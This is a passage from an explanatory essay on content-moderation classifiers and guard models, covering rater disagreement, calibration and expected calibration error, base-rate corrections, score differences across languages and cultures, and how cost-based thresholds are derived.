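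Reiter and colleagues gave seven language models the same tweets in 12 task designs. For example, some designs showed the tweets one at a time, others showed them in batches of six, and some asked about hate before offence. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's typical agreement with itself was 0.91 when it repeated the same task and 0.76 when the design changed. Agreement with the majority of human raters was only 0.54.

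Across all model and design combinations, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%. Much of that range comes from the choice of model. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6%, while the older GPT-4o-mini averaged 39.8%. A developer who ran one model three times with one design would see very consistent labels and might assume they were correct. That would again confuse a deterministic procedure with a determinate question, this time at an earlier stage than the validator.

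### Asking about features and asking about rules

Suppose a forum bans comments with any of three features, one of which is obscene language. A developer could collect labels by asking raters which of these features each comment contains, and count a comment as a violation if they tick at least one. Logically, this should give the same result as asking raters whether the comment breaks the rule.

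Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label items differently when asked which features an item has than when asked whether it breaks a rule. They wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and a policy for forum comments, each banning three features. For each of the four, they took 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people judged which features an item had, without seeing the rule. Another twenty saw the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

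People who judged only the features produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who had seen the rule were also less likely to say that the feature was present. The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told another group what the features were for, such as deciding whether a comment was respectful, so knowing more about the setting does not seem to explain it.

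They suggest the gap arises because people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. Wrongly deciding that a dog breaks the building's rules could lead to its owner losing their home, which is more serious than wrongly describing the dog as "large." The experiment shows the gap but doesn't test this explanation.

The gap carried over to trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on the feature labels and others on the direct judgments of violation, and tested them all against direct judgments. The models trained on features were less accurate and had more false positives under every rule. They lost about as much accuracy as models do when 20% to 40% of their training labels are randomly corrupted. For comments, switching a small model to direct judgments improved accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%. However,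 the comment results were noisy, and not every statistical test found a significant difference.

Balagopalan and colleagues name Perspective as a system that uses factual labels to enforce rules against toxic content. Their own evidence is weakest for text, however. Only 3.5% of individual comments received significantly different labels from the two groups, against 37.8% of meals. (With twenty raters on each side, only a large difference on a single item would be significant, so both figures probably miss smaller ones.)

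Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment directly in the three years since. Related work has turned to language models. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which some models' judgments about violations responded to a rule's wording and purpose much as people's do. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) gives models descriptive and normative versions of the same 697 scenarios. Neither paper tests whether a model that labels training data finds more violations when asked about features, so a developer who uses such a model would have to test this.

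### A dataset in which half the posts are disputed

After developers choose a question and collect people's answers, they usually take a majority vote to get a single label, which discards the record of who disagreed. Some datasets also publish the individual answers, so researchers can see what the vote removed.

HateXplain is a public dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the individual labels and found that the raters had disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 posts used for training. The majority labels used to train a model don't record which posts the raters disagreed about.

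Raters disagreed about 950 posts in the separate test set. For 405 of these (42.6%), they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that raters draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. If the disagreements had been spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, the share would have been about a third, so the concentration is noticeable but not overwhelming.

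The other 545 disputed posts may matter more for a pass/fail check, because at least one rater called each of them normal. A validator that fails both hateful and offensive text would fail all of the 405 whichever label won the vote, but for the 545, the vote could determine whether each one passes.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a classifier on the majority labels. Its overall accuracy was 69%, but it matched the majority on 80.1% of the posts that raters had agreed about and only 57.9% of the disputed ones. They also tried training on the proportions of votes, which gave 57.7% on disputed posts, and modelling 106 raters individually and averaging the predictions, which gave 54.5%. They conclude that better training can't solve the problem and that developers have to change how they collect labels.

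I don't think the accuracy figures establish that much.

The test counted the majority label as correct even for disputed posts, so it marked a model wrong for giving the dissenting rater's label. Accuracy on these posts would fall whether the raters held different values or one had clicked the wrong button.

The words that raters marked as the reason for their choice are better evidence. For each pair of raters who chose different labels for one of the 405 posts, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had marked by the number either had marked. If one rater marks four words and the other marks the same four plus a fifth, the overlap is 0.8. The overlap was above 0.5 for 58.2% of the pairs, and a visible cluster of pairs had marked exactly the same words. On average, raters who chose different labels overlapped about as much (0.586) as raters who chose the same one (0.568).

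The overlap counts against misreading as the main cause, because if one rater in each pair had misread the post, the two would probably have marked different words. It is weaker evidence that the raters' values differ, because two raters with the same values might mark the same slur and still disagree about what the researchers meant by "hateful".

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to separate different standards from mistakes. Suppose that 60% of all possible raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive, and that a developer picks three at random and uses the majority vote as the label. The label would be the minority view about 35% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4²). All three raters would agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), making this contested post look undisputed. Conversely, if 90% of raters would call a post hateful, three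 of them would still split 27% of the time, making the post look more disputed than it is.

### Mistakes, vague instructions and different values

Developers have good reason to treat some disagreement as error. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (2024) found that raters sometimes labelled long sentences as hate speech when they merely contained "MLK", the initials of Martin Luther King. *Annotation Sensitivity* suggests that boredom and fatigue may have lowered the quality of labels late in a task. Kumar and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks from their pilot, which left 225 of 300 responses. Rating hundreds of unpleasant comments for small payments is tedious, and probably not everyone does it carefully.

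One remedy is to give raters' answers different weights. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) recommends scoring raters for trustworthiness even when the labels are subjective. Jigsaw tested Perspective's raters on examples with "correct" answers before they began. Such tests are sensible if the examples are clear, but if the examples are contested, the developer will remove careful raters who disagree with the chosen answers, which makes agreement among the remaining raters look higher.

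Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three sources of disagreement. Raters may misunderstand the task or do it badly, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. To look for each, they used a dataset in which 123 people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe in 350 conversations. For each rater, they fitted a small set of readable rules that predicted the rater's labels from the conversation's content. They then compared these rules with those fitted to experts' labels.

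Some raters called conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot, so this was a mistake that clearer instructions might fix. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was good enough.

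Comparing the groups revealed disagreements that may reflect different values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before steering the conversation towards Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues also found replies that the majority of all raters considered safe but that most raters in some demographic group considered unsafe. Training a model on the majority labels would leave out those objections.

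Oesterling and colleagues admit that it can be hard to tell whether raters disagree because a policy is ambiguous or because their values differ. Their example is a policy requiring a model's output to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". If a developer adds a sentence defining equality, raters will probably agree more, but someone has to choose the definition. The greater agreement shows that raters can follow the new instruction, though they may still disagree about whether it is a good one.

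In one image study, the instructions seem to be at fault for disagreement between raters. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, collected 5,372 comments from raters judging the safety of AI-generated images. One image was meant to show red paint over a sleeping man. Twenty-eight responses marked it as violent and four as not harmful. Some raters wrote that it looked like blood, and one pointed out that it was described as paint. People with the same attitude to violence could disagree here if some judged the picture alone and others considered its description too.

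Carelessness is easier to test for, because careless errors should be hard to predict. A rater who clicks at random shouldn't show a consistent pattern, and should often give a different answer when asked about the same text a month later. If raters' dissent can be predicted from their other answers, it has a more stable cause than carelessness.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about requests of middling to fairly high harm, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the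 group's average ratings instead.

An improvement of five or six points is modest, but random clicking wouldn't produce it. Part of the improvement may come from people using the scale differently, since someone who rates everything high is predictable without having unusual values. Li and colleagues also chose their requests to include many borderline cases, and all their raters were in the United States, so we can't generalise the amount of disagreement they found to ordinary text or other countries.

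Raters' answers also vary somewhat with their backgrounds. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. But background doesn't predict an individual's answers well. In *PLURIHARMS*, raters' demographic and psychological traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. A developer who recruits one rater from each group therefore can't assume that this person will represent the rest of the group.

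The texts can also help predict where raters will disagree. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which arguments four raters would interpret differently when identifying the values behind them. The best model scored 0.80 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Disagreements would not be predictable if they came only from errors spread evenly over the texts, but they could be if vague instructions confused raters about the same texts every time.

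This evidence makes it unlikely that carelessness explains most of the disagreement, though it surely explains some. The evidence is much weaker on whether raters disagree because the instructions are vague or because their values differ. Kumar and colleagues report that 85% of the comments they studied drew some disagreement, but that figure doesn't measure moral division. They deliberately oversampled comments likely to divide raters and counted a difference between "slightly toxic" and "moderately toxic" as disagreement.

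Developers can deal with mistakes and vague instructions without a vote. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply moderation rules to images and text, two trained raters independently broke written policies into individual rules, and an adjudicator resolved their remaining disagreements. Raters first practised on a shared set of difficult examples. The purpose was to establish when the evidence supports a rule and when to treat a case as underdetermined, "not to force agreement on inherently ambiguous cases". A majority vote between "toxic" and "not toxic" has no option for underdetermined cases, so a rater who thinks the policy doesn't settle a case still has to choose one of the two labels.

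## What the score measures, and whether it means the same across languages and cultures

A classifier trained on raters' labels gives each new text a score, and the pass/fail verdict comes later. Suppose the bank's politeness check scores a draft reply at 0.8 for rudeness. People interpret such a score in at least four ways, and the right score for the same reply could differ under each interpretation.

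| Reading | What 0.8 would mean for the reply | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | The model favours "rude" over "polite" by four to one | See whether about 80% of replies with this score carry the label "rude" |
| The share of people who object | Eight customers in ten would call the reply rude | Survey the customers |
| Severity | The reply is very rude | Collect ratings on a scale from mild to extreme |
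| The probability of a broken rule | There is an 80% chance that the reply breaks the bank's policy | Ask whoever rules on the policy to decide a sample of replies |

The share of people who object to a reply is easy to confuse with the severity of their objections. Kumar and colleagues had raters use a five-point scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". Suppose ten people use it to rate two of the bank's replies. All ten find a curt reply slightly toxic. Four find a joke extremely toxic, and the other six find it not toxic. The share who object is 100% for the curt reply and 40% for the joke. But if the scale runs from 0 to 4, the average severity is 1 for the curt reply and 1.6 for the joke. A developer who wants to catch the worse reply has to decide whether to score share or severity.

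Jigsaw's guidance on Perspective has led to more than one interpretation. On GitHub, a developer trying to interpret a different classifier quoted a passage from Perspective's documentation in which a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". The developer wanted to know whether the other classifier's scores were probabilities of this kind or measures of extent.

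The site modsys gives similar guidance, apparently copied from Perspective's documentation. It equates a score of 0.9 with nine people in ten, but it also describes comments scored between 0.3 and 0.7 as ones "about which the model is uncertain". These two readings conflict. If half of all readers would object to a comment, a model that predicts the share should score it 0.5, and it may do so with high confidence. A moderator who sees 0.5 can't tell whether readers would be divided or the model is uncertain. In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw describes the score as based on the "perceived impact" of a text on a conversation, which sounds more like severity.

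Guard models produce a number by a different route. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual method. The guard model is about to write either "safe" or "unsafe", and it has a raw value, called a logit, for each word. The software converts the two logits into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

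If the logit for "unsafe" is higher by 1.39, the result is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. This score reflects which word the model is likely to write next. Developers have to measure whether it matches the opinions of eight people in ten, or anything else outside the model.

### How to measure calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its scores match frequencies. Of all the texts it scores at 0.8, 80% really have the property in question. No test set has enough texts at exactly 0.8 to check this, so researchers sort texts into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare averages. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

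ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of texts and |Bₘ| is the number in bin m. acc(Bₘ) is the proportion of texts in the bin that the model classified correctly, and conf(Bₘ) is the model's average confidence across all texts in the bin. Confidence is always in the answer the model chose, so a toxicity score of 0.1 counts as a confidence of 0.9 in "not toxic".

Suppose a model classifies 60 texts with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 80% right, and another 40 with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting them by each group's share of the texts gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident, since its accuracy is lower than its confidence in both groups.

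A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful check. If 2% of texts are toxic, a program that scores every text at 0.02 has an ECE of zero and never catches anything.

The average can also hide errors concentrated in one label. Suppose a model classifies 100 texts with a confidence of 0.9 and calls 50 of them toxic. If 40 of those 50 are toxic and none of the other 50 are, the model is right about 90 texts, so the bin has no calibration error. But 20% of the texts that failed were not toxic, so their writers were wrongly accused twice as often as the score implies.

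Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and G. (2026) make a related criticism in *Beyond ECE*. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts a given gap between confidence and accuracy equally at every level of confidence, and they show that ECE can stay small no matter how large the risk from overconfidence becomes. They propose a different measure, which equals 1 when calibration is perfect. They also found, on fifteen real datasets, that standard methods for recalibrating a trained model can still leave it with a risky pattern of confidence.

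### Calibration when raters disagree

All these measurements compare scores with raters' labels, so the way a developer makes the labels determines what a well-calibrated score would be.

Suppose the bank has a hundred replies, and 60% of all possible raters would call each of them rude. If one rater labels each reply, about 60 get the label "rude", so a calibrated classifier should score these replies at 0.6. If three raters label each reply and the majority decides, about 65 get the label, and the calibrated score rises to 0.65. With a thousand raters per reply, nearly all hundred get the label, and the score is close to 1. The calibrated score therefore depends on how many raters the developer uses, even when opinions of the replies stay the same.

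A developer who wants the score to represent the share of people who object can compare it with the share of raters who objected, without reducing their ratings to a majority vote. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to work this way, with scores that reflect how much people agree.

If the score is supposed to be the probability that a reply breaks the bank's policy, the bank would need someone with authority over the policy to rule on a sample of replies. Those rulings would be a better target for the score than either the proportion or the majority. A developer could then check whether that person called 80% of the replies scored at 0.8 "rude". Customers might still disagree with the rulings, but the score would have a definite meaning.

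### The base-rate problem

A score calibrated on one set of texts can be badly wrong on another. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set of comments, half of them toxic. They conclude that the scores don't correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is or how much raters agree about it.

On a set like that, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. Since toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common there, a toxic comment is nine times as likely as a non-toxic one to get this score. In a real product, toxic comments are usually much rarer. If they make up 2% of the total, the odds before anyone looks at the text are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 9 to 49, so the probability that a comment with this score is toxic is 9/58, or about 16%.

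Counting texts gives the same answer. Of 10,000 texts, 200 are toxic and 9,800 are not. Suppose 9% of the toxic texts and 1% of the others score about 0.9. Then 18 toxic texts and 98 harmless ones have this score, so roughly five in six are harmless.

For any score s from the balanced set and any real proportion of toxic texts r, the corrected odds are:

s / (1 − s) × r / (1 − r)

If 10% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has a 50% probability of being toxic. If 2% are, a text would have to score about 0.998 to have a 90% probability. Correcting for how common toxic texts are changes the probability for each text but not the order of the scores, so the texts with the highest scores are still the most likely to be toxic.

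This calculation assumes that toxic and harmless texts in the product each resemble their counterparts in the balanced set. That assumption probably fails for a bank's chatbot, because its rude replies are likely to be curt or condescending, while Jigsaw's comments came from public arguments. The developer also needs to know the real proportion of toxic texts in the product, which depends on how toxic a text must be to count. In the sample that Kumar and colleagues collected, raters called 8% of comments "very" or "extremely" toxic and another 39% "slightly" or "moderately" toxic. The base rate in that sample is 8% if only the first group counts as toxic and 47% if both do.

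### How well calibrated current guard models are

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of 13 guard models on seven datasets. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the best average, 8.8%, and the worst was 25.8%. Scores also vary widely between datasets, as the figures for six of the models show (in percent, lower is better).

| Guard model | XSTest responses | BeaverTails | OpenAI moderation set | PHTest (harmless prompts) | Average of all seven |
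|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 1.9 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.5 | 26.6 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 2.1 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 23.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 3.4 | 27.1 | 15.5 | 7.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.2 | 12.0 | 26.9 | 23.5 | 13.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 3.3 | 17.6 | 27.3 | 65.4 | 25.8 |

All six models look well calibrated on the XSTest responses, but none does on every dataset. PHTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Granite Guardian 2B passed only 28% of them, which explains its very large error there. These prompts are harder than ordinary text, so the PHTest column exaggerates the problem, but most of what a deployed check reads is also harmless.

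The two Llama Guard models have the opposite pattern, doing well on PHTest and badly on BeaverTails, where they miss many texts that the dataset counts as unsafe. This may be partly because the models and the dataset define "unsafe" differently. To compare the models, Lek and colleagues treated any label meaning harmful, toxic, against policy or deserving refusal as "unsafe". A guard model that faithfully applies a narrower policy would look overconfident on a dataset with a broader one. Its ECE would measure disagreement about what is unsafe as well as any fault in its probabilities.

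Unlike most guard models, which predict a label from a text, LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and compares the two. To turn this comparison into a probability, Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, and they trained the model on equal numbers of each. That assumption brings back the base-rate problem seen with Perspective. In a product where 2% of texts are unsafe, a score of 0.9 would again mean about a 16% chance that the text is unsafe. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that developers often don't know the real proportion of unsafe texts.

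It is hard to say whether calibration has improved over time. When Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models in 2024, the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. The averages in the 2026 study are mostly lower, but that study also found lower errors for the same models. WildGuard's error on the OpenAI moderation set was 33.8% in the 2024 study and 20.6% in the 2026 one, and Llama Guard 3's was 13.9% and 7.1%. These models hadn't been retrained, so the difference presumably comes from how they were tested, such as the instructions they were given or how the researchers binned the scores. A difference between ECE figures from two papers may therefore reflect the papers' methods rather than the models' calibration.

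Liu and colleagues also found that most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. They excluded commercial moderation services because they thought those services' scores couldn't simply be read as probabilities. On prompts that attackers had written to get past a model's defences, WildGuard classified well but had an ECE of 34.9%, so a check can distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones well and still give misleading probabilities.

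Developers can often reduce the error without building a new model. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the logits by a single number fitted to labelled examples. Dividing by 2 would turn the earlier score of 0.8 into 0.67, although the model itself is unchanged. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard model that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. Retraining can also help. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports an ECE of 28% on BeaverTails for a small version of Llama Guard 3, and found that training Llama Guard models to respond consistently to paraphrases cut their error by 35% to 40%.

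*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares a label-only guard model with one that writes out its reasoning first, and reports that 99.8% of the reasoning model's scores were at zero or one. Such a model's reasoning has probably settled which word it will give as its verdict, so the score reveals almost nothing about how close the case was. A developer who sees 1.0 on nearly every failed text can't conclude from this that the cases were clear.

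### German, Hindi and the same score

A given Perspective score did not mean the same thing across languages, although developers who install one check for several languages usually assume that scores are comparable.

In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues scored more than a million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English translations. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a simulation using a random sample of 10,000, a platform that removed every tweet scoring above 0.7 would remove ten times more tweets in German than in translation.

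To account for the possibility that translation software softens insults, Nogara and colleagues translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, a difference that rudeness is unlikely to explain. A handful of exact scores, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, while scores in other languages were spread out smoothly. This pattern points to a fault in the model, though Nogara and colleagues couldn't trace the cause because they had no access to the model's workings.

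A higher threshold for German would reduce the number of tweets wrongly removed, but it couldn't separate a harmless tweet from an abusive one with the same score. The size of the necessary correction is also uncertain. Nogara and colleagues report that the gap between German and English scores grows as the German score rises. Some of that growth would appear even without a bias against German, because texts chosen for their high German scores include some that scored too high by chance.

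Perspective had the opposite problem with Hindi. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) put a common Hindi term of abuse into an English sentence, which Perspective scored at 0.10. The same sentence with the equivalent English insult scored 0.97. "Presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, scored 0.18, compared with 0.71 when they spelled out its meaning. Perspective evidently didn't recognize these words, so adjusting the threshold wouldn't have helped. A threshold below 0.10 would also have failed a great many harmless sentences.

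Ghosh and colleagues also found that harmless sentences could score high. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17, though both only say where someone is from. An Indian forum that used Perspective in 2021 could therefore have failed a remark about Tamil people and passed a vicious insult. The Perspective API site now lists Hindi and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English) as supported languages, so these scores may be out of date.

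### Whether the language gaps have narrowed

Tests of newer guard models mostly compare verdicts, and they usually report F1, a measure that reaches 100 only if a model catches every unsafe text and flags nothing else. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports results for a multilingual test set on which two guard models from 2024 do much worse in some languages than in others. WildGuard falls from 93.9 in English to 74.8 in French and 17.3 in Arabic, and NemoGuard from 95.4 to 72.5 and 21.1. The 2025 model Qwen3Guard 4B scores 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic. It scores lower in Indonesian, at 75.3, but still far above WildGuard's 41.5. For widely spoken languages, the best models have closed much of the gap.

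A model can have similar scores in two languages and still do poorly in both. Llama Guard 4, for example, scores 44.4 in Arabic and 37.6 in English on the same test.

The gap remains wide for African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests guard models in ten of them, including Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. The test starts from questions meant to provoke harmful answers, written by 155 health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other specialists in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules. For each policy, other models wrote one conversation in which a chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke a rule. Abdullahi and colleagues translated the policies and conversations with Google Translate and discarded translations that scored poorly for quality. The guard models then judged whether the chatbot had followed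 the rules.

| Guard model | Everything in English | Conversation in an African language, policy in English | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

The figures are F1 scores. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score fell far more than the smaller one's when the policy was also translated, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. PolyGuard, trained on many languages, had a negligible gap, but its scores were mediocre in every condition.

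Because the policy stays the same and only the language changes, a falling score here must come from the model understanding the text less well or the translation altering it, rather than from different values. Abdullahi and colleagues had native speakers check samples in four of the languages and relied on automated quality scores for the rest, so translation errors may explain some of the fall.

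Neither test measures whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to the same probability in different languages. A model could reach the same F1 in English and Arabic while being much more overconfident in one of them, so a developer who reuses an English threshold would have to check this separately. A simpler problem is text in an unsupported language. Protect AI lists English as the only language its bias scanner supports, but a classifier of this type will still produce a score for a Polish sentence.

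### Ten per cent of texts and five per cent of the variance

People who fully understand a text may still judge it differently because of where they grew up. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to measure how much this matters. They searched 1,062 candidate papers for safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and their country, and found only eight.

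They assigned each rater to a cultural zone on a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the World Values Survey. The map places countries along two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Each zone groups countries with similar values, even if they aren't neighbours. The "Latin America" zone, for example, includes both Guatemala and the Philippines.

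Saakyan and colleagues then fitted multilevel models, which divide the variation in ratings between several sources. In the simplest version:

rating = overall average + rater effect + item effect + remainder

The rater effect is a person's general tendency to find things harmful, and the item effect is how harmful people generally find a given text or image. If culture influences how strict people are, adding cultural zone to the model should explain some of the differences between raters.

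Adding cultural zone significantly improved the model for six of the eight datasets, and again for six after controlling for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. But cultural zone explained only 5.08% of the variance between raters on average, with a median of about 3% and a range of 0.4% to 18.4%. The highest value comes from a dataset in which each culture's raters judged a different set of images, which makes it harder to separate the raters' strictness from the content of the images.

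When culture explains only a small share of the variance in strictness, cultures still overlap a great deal. Suppose the difference between two equally large groups explains 5% of the variance, and strictness follows a bell curve in each. A randomly chosen person from the stricter group will then be stricter than a randomly chosen person from the other only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ.

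Saakyan and colleagues' other main result, which sounds more alarming, concerns items that raters from exactly one of the map's four quadrants would probably consider unsafe. A developer who recruited no raters from that quadrant would label the item safe. Such items made up between 10.9% and 13.9% of the four largest usable datasets. One was a comment attacking the Catholic Church, which all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found harmful, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did.

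The figure of roughly 10% depends on a fairly generous definition. Each quadrant has an estimated probability that most of its people would call the item unsafe. An item counts if the combined probability that one quadrant would object and the others wouldn't is above 0.5. A quadrant needs only three raters to be included. If two out of three raters in one quadrant object and none of three in another does, the combined probability is about 0.64, so the item counts. On datasets with graded ratings, anything above "completely safe" was generally treated as an objection. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 lowers the proportion to about 3%. Some items would also qualify if raters were shuffled into quadrants at random, since small groups often differ by chance.

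Even so, the true proportion is unlikely to be negligible, and it needn't conflict with the small share of variance (5%), which concerns how strict people are across all the items they rate. Two groups can be equally strict on average and still object to different things. The traditional raters who objected to the comment about the Church might be more relaxed than secular raters about something else. In another dataset, 11 of 15 raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant objected to a text praising Uganda for fighting homosexuality, compared with 1 of 5 from the secular, survival-focused quadrant.

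### Why a threshold for each country is a poor remedy

Giving each country its own threshold would adjust average strictness, which is the part of the disagreement that culture explains least well. The check would become stricter or more lenient about everything in a given country.

Changing the threshold also can't change the order in which a classifier ranks texts. Suppose the classifier scores the comment about the Church at 0.5 and the text about Uganda at 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, only the text about Uganda fails; with 0.4, both fail, and with 0.8, both pass. No threshold fails the comment about the Church and passes the text about Uganda, though many people in a given country might well judge them that way. To reproduce their judgment, a developer would need different labels or a different policy.

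Adjusting the threshold for German tweets is easier to justify than lowering it in a country whose people are thought to take offence more easily. If an English text and its equally rude German translation get different scores, the scoring is faulty, and adjusting the threshold corrects for this without taking a position on how rude people should be. A developer who lowers the threshold for a country is deciding that everyone there should live by the local average, despite evidence that the average describes individuals badly.

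The people most at risk are those who disagree with the majority. If most raters in a country see nothing wrong with a post that attacks gay people, a check tuned to their opinion will pass it, even though gay people in that country may read it. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as a culture oversimplifies, and that national figures miss regional differences. *UbuntuGuard*, for instance, groups speakers of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba under Nigeria.

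Asking local people is still better than guessing. Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters in each of seven countries to judge words unusually common in tweets that Perspective had scored as toxic. Indian raters found words that had raised Perspective's scores, such as "muslim" and "feminist", about as inoffensive as words that had hardly affected the scores. This supported the researchers' suspicion that the high scores were mistakes. Raters in Nigeria, however, found the corresponding group of words more offensive than the researchers had expected. Each word received five ratings, which is enough to reveal a surprise like this but not to establish what Nigerians think.

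Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four language models could imitate raters from each culture, which could save developers money. On the one text dataset with ratings from all four quadrants, the models did no better overall than a rule that calls everything unsafe. Models they trained for the purpose were more useful for finding texts on which cultures were likely to differ, with an F1 of about 72 out of 100. A developer could use such a model to decide which texts to show to a wider range of people.

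Usage can also differ within a country. "Queer" was long an insult, and many LGBTQ people now use it proudly of themselves, while others still hear it as abuse. Members of other groups have reclaimed slurs too, often for use only among themselves. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All five too often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that quoted hateful language to challenge it. They also missed a lot of hatred expressed without slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people.

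Two people in the same city can post the same sentence containing a slur, one to greet a friend and the other to insult a stranger. If the software sends a classifier only the sentence, the classifier has to give both posts the same score.

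## Where the threshold comes from and what it decides

Suppose the bank's politeness check gives a draft reply a rudeness score of 0.3, and the score is calibrated, so that 30% of replies with this score are rude. The bank can't decide whether to send the reply from the score alone. A 30% chance of rudeness is reason enough to withhold it if a rude reply would do serious harm and withholding a reply would do hardly any, but not if the harms are reversed.

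### What each error costs

A short calculation turns the two harms into a threshold. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, here a rude reply that goes out, and let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, a polite reply that the check holds back. Of 100 replies scored at 0.3, 30 are rude and 70 are polite. Sending them all costs 30 × C_FN, and holding them all back costs 70 × C_FP. For any calibrated score p, the bank does better to fail a reply when:

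p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FN + C_FP) > C_FP. Failing a text therefore becomes the cheaper choice above this score:

threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

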